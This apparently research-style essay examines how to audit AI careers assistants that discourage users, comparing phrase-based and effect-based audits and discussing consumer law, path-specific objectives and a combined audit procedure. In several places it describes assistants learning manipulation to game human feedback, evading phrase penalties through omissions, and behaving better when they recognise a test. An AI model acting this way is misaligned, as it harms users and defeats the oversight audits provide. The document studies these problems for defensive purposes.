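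Even records of what people do make a bad target if more always counts as better. An assistant rewarded for every application would push unsuitable candidates to apply. The reward should be highest when the assistant's readers apply at the same rate as readers of the reference advice, and lower if they apply more or less often.

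## Should effect audits replace content audits or supplement them?

Effect-based audits should supplement content audits in general, but replace them for deciding whether an assistant has become less discouraging, because a fall in flagged phrases can't establish that. Developers still need content audits to screen new versions before anyone reads their advice, to find out what to fix, and to catch manipulation that is wrong regardless of its effect. Nobody appears to have run both kinds of audit on the same assistant and compared them, so this recommendation rests on argument and on analogous evidence from politics, shopping and health.

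### The case for replacement

An auditor who wanted to drop content audits could argue like this:

1. The harm a discouraging assistant does lies in its effect on what people expect and aim for.
2. The wording of a message predicts that effect poorly.
3. Pressure to avoid certain wording makes the prediction worse.

So auditors should measure the effect and stop checking the wording.

The first premise is almost true by definition, because unwarranted lowering of expectations is an effect, and a gloomy message that changes nobody's mind doesn't have that effect. But a message can be wrong in other ways, and auditors might reasonably look for those too.

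The second premise holds for counts of suspicious phrases, but not for every kind of reading. In one experiment on policy views, manipulative cues more than tripled without a detectable difference in effect. In the vaccine research, one quality of the headlines did predict their effect. Classifiers that also read the customer's message recognised exploitation far better than word counts did.

The third premise depends on what developers do with the audit results. A list of phrases that an auditor keeps private doesn't affect training. If developers penalise the phrases, the link between wording and effect weakens only if the reward still favours lower expectations and the assistant has other ways to lower them. Measures of effect also become less reliable once developers train on them. The premise is therefore a reason not to use either kind of audit as a training target, and it doesn't favour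 one over the other.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because it also requires effect audits to do everything useful that content audits do, and they can't.

### Speed, early warning and repair

Suppose a company updates its assistant every two weeks, and a trial with a month's follow-up takes six weeks. By the time the results arrive, the company has released three more versions. A language-model judge can read thousands of replies from each version within hours.

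Screening a model's replies before a trial protects the participants, who would otherwise read advice that nobody had checked, even if the company held back the version until the trial finished. Akbulut and colleagues give two further reasons for examining a model's behaviour before release. Developers can observe behaviour reliably in advance, and if some behaviours turned out to predict harm strongly, checking for them could replace measuring the harm itself. Of these two reasons, only the first has much support so far.

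Trials also tend to miss rare messages. Suppose the assistant tells a nurse, once in 50,000 conversations, that she would be a danger to patients as a doctor. A trial in which 1,570 people talk to the assistant has about a 3% chance of including that message, while a search through the company's logs could find it in seconds.

A trial might show that the assistant lowers nurses' expectations by 17 points more than reference advice does, but developers can't tell from that number which sentences to change. Somebody has to read the replies and notice that they leave out bursaries. A second trial can then test whether mentioning them helps.

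### Manipulation that fails, or does some good

Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that her patients will suffer if she leaves the ward and that a good nurse wouldn't consider it. She finds this absurd and applies anyway. The message caused no unwarranted lowering of her expectations, but most people would still object to it.

The reason is what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, the harm of attempting to manipulate someone. Rational persuasion relies on facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator tries to get around that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Noggle, Akbulut and colleagues treat the attempt as *pro tanto* harmful, meaning that it always counts against an act, even if something else outweighs it.

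A harder case is manipulation that leads someone to the truth. If the appeal to guilt lowers the nurse's estimate from 60% to the accurate 40%, an effect audit records a perfect result. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al.) discusses similar cases, such as changing the default on organ-donor forms to get more people to register. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, but it arguably still harms people by overriding their autonomy or deliberation. The nurse now has the right estimate for a bad reason, so she couldn't defend it to a colleague, and another appeal to guilt might change it.

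One objection is that an AI system may not intend anything, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, Susser and others define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Baron requires only that the manipulator intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. An assistant that learned appeals to guilt from its training data may not be manipulating anyone under the stricter definition. Under Baron's, the developer might be, because a company that trains for user satisfaction and never checks how its assistant produces it is arguably reckless about the means.

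Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will reject the idea of process harm. They still have a reason to record failed attempts, because an appeal to guilt that one nurse dismisses may work on another, who may not be in the trial.

In practice, definitions of manipulation also tend to cover too much. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Kenton and others that might classify a story as harmful because it plays on the reader's emotions. A language-model judge that flagged every emotional appeal would also flag sincere encouragement. So a flag for manipulation should prompt a person to read the message rather than trigger an automatic penalty.

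### Where each audit goes wrong

Messages can differ in whether they contain a flagged phrase and whether they cause unwarranted lowering. In each case below, the nurse starts at 60% and the accurate figure is 40%.

| | Unwarranted lowering | No unwarranted lowering |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | "I'm afraid medical school is out of reach for you." She ends at 25%. | "A place this year is unrealistic, because you've missed the exam. Next year, about four in ten applicants with your record will get in." She ends at 40%. |
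| **Unflagged** | "Medical schools see many wonderful applicants, and about one in five gets a place." She ends at 25%. | "About four in ten applicants with your record get a place, and bursaries cover half the cost." She ends at 40%. |

A phrase-level content audit correctly classifies "out of reach" and the plain reply with the bursaries, but it wrongly flags the honest warning about the exam and misses the harm done by "one in five".

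An effect-based audit can get all four right, as long as enough people read each kind of message and the reference advice is sound. Its mistakes are mostly statistical. It may miss a small effect, or a large effect on a small group, and it can't show what a single reply did to the nurse who received it.

If a judge flags the failed appeal to guilt, it belongs in the same cell as the honest warning about the exam, because neither message causes an unwarranted lowering of expectations. A person who reads the two messages can easily tell them apart, which an effect audit can't do.

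Penalising phrases can remove honest warnings and leave unwarranted discouragement in forms that a phrase audit can't detect. Suppose that out of 10,000 replies, 1,000 use flagged phrases to discourage people without warrant, and 500 use them to give honest warnings. Developers penalise the phrases, and the flag rate drops from 15% to zero. If 600 of the discouraging replies now work through omissions, and 200 of the honest warnings have disappeared without a replacement, then 600 readers are still too pessimistic and another 200 are too hopeful, even though the phrase audit's results look like complete success.

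### Would effect audits encourage false hope?

If auditors treat lower expectations as harm, developers may make their assistants encourage everyone to pursue their goals. Comparing the assistant's advice with reference advice avoids penalising honest bad news, but it doesn't remove this risk completely.

The definition of unwarranted lowering is one-sided. An assistant that leaves every nurse at 60% causes none, so a developer who cared only about that measure could get a perfect score by having the assistant encourage everyone. The audit should therefore also report when an assistant is too encouraging.

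Undue pessimism may be the worse error, because it could end a nurse's career, whereas undue optimism might waste ten weeks of exam preparation. An auditor who gives pessimism more weight brings back some push towards optimism, but she can calculate how much. Suppose she thinks the nurse's true chance of success is equally likely to lie anywhere between 30% and 45%, and counts each point of undue pessimism as three times as bad as a point of undue optimism. Expected harm is then lowest if the advice leads the nurse to estimate the chance at about 41%, a figure that is 75% likely to be too high. With equal weights, the best estimate would be 37.5%. The difference is less than four points, and it shrinks if better data narrow the range.

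Penalties on phrases are more likely to encourage false hope, because they apply to the word "unrealistic" whether or not the plan is realistic.

### How the law treats wording and effect

Regulators had to choose between judging words and judging effects long before AI developers did. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product.

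The FTC judges the "net impression" of a message as a whole. Its statement quotes a court decision against "emphasizing isolated words or phrases apart from their context", and warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. It can often work out what a message implies by studying it, but when it can't, it requires outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand the message. This is close to using effect audits as a supplement to content audits.

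The FTC's deception test is narrower than a comparison with reference advice. Quoting the 20% admission rate without the 40% rate for people like the nurse could count as deceptive, because the first figure misleads her without the second. Leaving out bursaries is less clearly deceptive, because the FTC doesn't treat every omission of helpful information as deception. The test also applies only to decisions about products and services, which may not include giving up on medical school.

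The agency has kept this approach. In the Federal Register (2016), it applied the net-impression test to an advertisement's format as well as its words. The FTC's *Protecting Consumers from Fraud and Deception*, a page of business guidance and events, still lists an item about seafood called "Mind your net impression".

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities similarly judge a practice by whether it is likely to lead the average consumer to a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that authorities needn't prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

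On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps the rules about accurate but misleading information and about omitting material information that the average consumer needs. It also contains fixed prohibitions, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts 52 practices that would be unfair in all cases. For some other practices, such as selling random rewards in games without disclosing the odds, The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that authorities wouldn't need to show a likely effect on consumers' decisions. The fixed rules would let authorities punish familiar abuses quickly, and the effect test would cover unlisted ones. The Brussels Times' *European Commission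 to better protect consumers from online scams* reported that the European Parliament and member states had yet to give their views, so the directive remains in place for now.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act deals with manipulation by AI systems directly, and it applies only when four conditions are all met:

- A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
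- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't apply to manipulative wording alone or to a harmful effect alone. It wouldn't cover an appeal to guilt that was never likely to work, or an omission that changed people's plans but wasn't one of the listed techniques.

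The Commission's guidelines discuss cases close to the nurse's. They don't require intent, and they note that a system may learn manipulative techniques because these let it "game" human feedback. One example is a wellbeing chatbot designed to support healthy living that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them into dangerous habits. The guidelines also list misdirection (drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another) as a possible subliminal technique. A reply that dwells on lost weekends resembles this. However, the ban may not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

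Significant harm is the hardest condition for a discouraging careers assistant to meet. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A lost medical career could be a lasting financial harm, but the guidelines' wellbeing chatbot example involves heart attacks, and the effect on individuals should be material and significant in each case. If an assistant puts off 1,400 out of 100,000 nurses, each of the 1,400 may lose a great deal, but nobody can identify them. A randomised trial could at least show that the harm is likely, and the guidelines call for an assessment based on scientific methods and information about real behaviour. The assessment usually concerns the average member of the affected group, but authorities may consider particular individuals when manipulation is personalised, which matters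 for an assistant that discourages only a few susceptible users.

These readings are provisional. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The ban took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that authorities had announced no enforcement action under Article 5. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 left the manipulation ban in place. It also added two prohibitions on AI-generated sexual images, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

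### Removing the incentive instead

Neither kind of audit changes the reward, so the pressure to lower expectations remains. Developers could try to remove that pressure by rewarding accurate beliefs or by excluding influence on aspirations from what the system optimises.

Rewarding accuracy works well in the two-carrier model, where x₁ and x₂ are the unwarranted lowering from phrases and from consolation, and E is their total. Suppose that developers leave the phrases alone and subtract a penalty on the total effect:

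wE − bE²/2 − c·x₁²/2 − c·x₂²/2 − kE²/2

At the best mix, the total is E = 2w / (2(b + k) + c). With w = 12, b = 2 and c = 2, raising k from 0 to 10 reduces the total from 4 to 0.92, and raising it to 100 reduces the total to 0.12. A penalty on phrases alone cannot reduce it below 3. Because the new penalty is squared, it also discourages excessive optimism.

E is hard to measure. Developers could compare people's beliefs with what later happens to them, but a nurse who never applies produces no result to compare. The system can also make beliefs more accurate by changing the outcome. If a nurse believes her chance is 40% and it really is 40%, the average squared error of her belief is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the assistant persuades her not to bother preparing, so that her chance falls to 5% and she knows it, the error is only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A system that maximised this kind of accuracy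 would therefore have an incentive to make her failure predictable. Comparing her belief with reference advice avoids this problem, but then the reward depends on a reference that people may dispute. Neither measure protects her aspirations, since she can hold an accurate belief and still give up.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to exclude influence on people's aspirations from a system's reward. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their method gives a system credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part. Developers calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action.

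Their example is a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the system calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

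The nurse's aspiration is the delicate part. A crude formula defines satisfaction as attainment minus aspiration. Suppose the default is reference advice, which would lower her aspiration from 8 to 7.

| Reply | Attainment | Actual aspiration | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| Reference advice | 5 | 7 | −2 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| Coaching | 6 | 7 | −1 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

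Discouragement ranks above coaching on the ordinary score but below it on the path-specific score. The method also doesn't hold her to her original aim of 8, because the default allows her aspiration to fall to 7.

But discouragement and reference advice now have the same score, because the method removes the reward for lowering her aspiration without adding a penalty. If users happen to like consoling replies for some other reason, the assistant will console them, and their aspirations will fall as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. They found a similar problem in their own simulation of an article recommender. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations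 caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

The method is also hard to apply to real people. The nurse rates the assistant after reading its reply, so developers never see the rating she would have given with her aspiration unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify such effects over more than one step without further assumptions. Developers could simulate the missing ratings, but simulated users don't reliably reproduce how messages affect people. Developers would also need a causal model that separates aspirations from beliefs and moods, and a way to observe all three.

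Choosing what to treat as delicate is also a moral decision. If a nurse doesn't apply only because she lacks confidence, a good adviser would help her aim higher. But a system with a path-specific objective that treats her aim as delicate gets no credit for any benefit that comes from changing it.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish hiding an incentive in this way from removing it, for example by restricting what a system can do or heavily penalising its influence on people. If the careers assistant were limited to answering factual questions, it could still choose which facts to include. A heavy penalty on all influence would also penalise the assistant for correcting the nurse's mistaken 60%. Carroll and colleagues also note that short optimisation horizons leave fewer opportunities for manipulation, so developers could avoid rewarding long-term satisfaction. However, ratings at the end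 of a chat tend to reward flattery.

### A combined procedure

Changing the reward is worth trying, but developers would still need to check whether it worked. The procedure proposed below combines the two kinds of audit, though nobody appears to have tested it.

1. **Set some carriers aside.** Before training, the developer lists the phrases it will penalise, if any, and a few other carriers, such as consolation and missing bursaries, that it will count but never penalise.
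2. **Screen every version.** The developer checks replies with a phrase list, a language-model judge and a comparison with reference advice. It uses the results to hold back versions and to send doubtful replies to human reviewers, and doesn't add them to the reward.
3. **Run regular effect trials.** Every three months, and after any change to the reward, an independent auditor randomly assigns people to the current version, a frozen earlier version, reference advice or an unrelated conversation. The developer never trains on the results.
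4. **Compare phrases with effects.** The auditor raises an alarm if flagged phrases have fallen but unwarranted lowering hasn't fallen as far as it should have.
5. **Respond to the cause.** After an alarm, the developer withdraws the version or changes the reward. It doesn't simply add the new carrier to the list of penalties. The auditor then tests the revised version on new people.

The auditor needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Suppose the earlier version caused 17 points of unwarranted lowering, and experiments showed that 8 of those points came from the flagged phrases. If the phrases disappear and nothing replaces them, 9 points should remain. If the auditor measures 15 points in the trial, with a margin of error of 3, she raises the alarm, because even the low end of the range, 12, is above 9. If the margin of error were 10, she should report the result as inconclusive, not as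 a pass. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a margin of 3 requires about 530 people in each group.

If flagged phrases increase while unwarranted expectation-lowering falls, the assistant may have become blunter and more accurate, and the developer should be cautious about penalising it.

The procedure can still fail. A trial of this size won't detect an assistant that discourages only 2% of its users. The estimate that phrases caused 8 of the 17 points may be wrong, which would make the threshold wrong too. An assistant might also behave better when it recognises a test, as the Commission's guidelines mention. It is less likely to recognise a trial with real nurses, because they write much as ordinary users do.

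Effect audits would also be expensive. With four groups of 530, each trial needs 2,120 people. If recruiting and following up each person costs £15, a trial would cost about £32,000 and four trials a year about £127,000, before paying for staff, reviewers and the reference advice. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between groups would take 6,280 people per trial and roughly triple the cost. Some participants will also read advice that discourages them. Even if every version exactly met the threshold, four trials a year would produce at least one false alarm in about one year out of ten.

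For a product with a million users, £127,000 is about 13p per user, which seems reasonable for advice on decisions as hard to reverse as choosing a career. A small developer with 5,000 users would have to spend about £25 per user, but it could share a panel of participants with similar companies, or run a trial only when it changes the reward.
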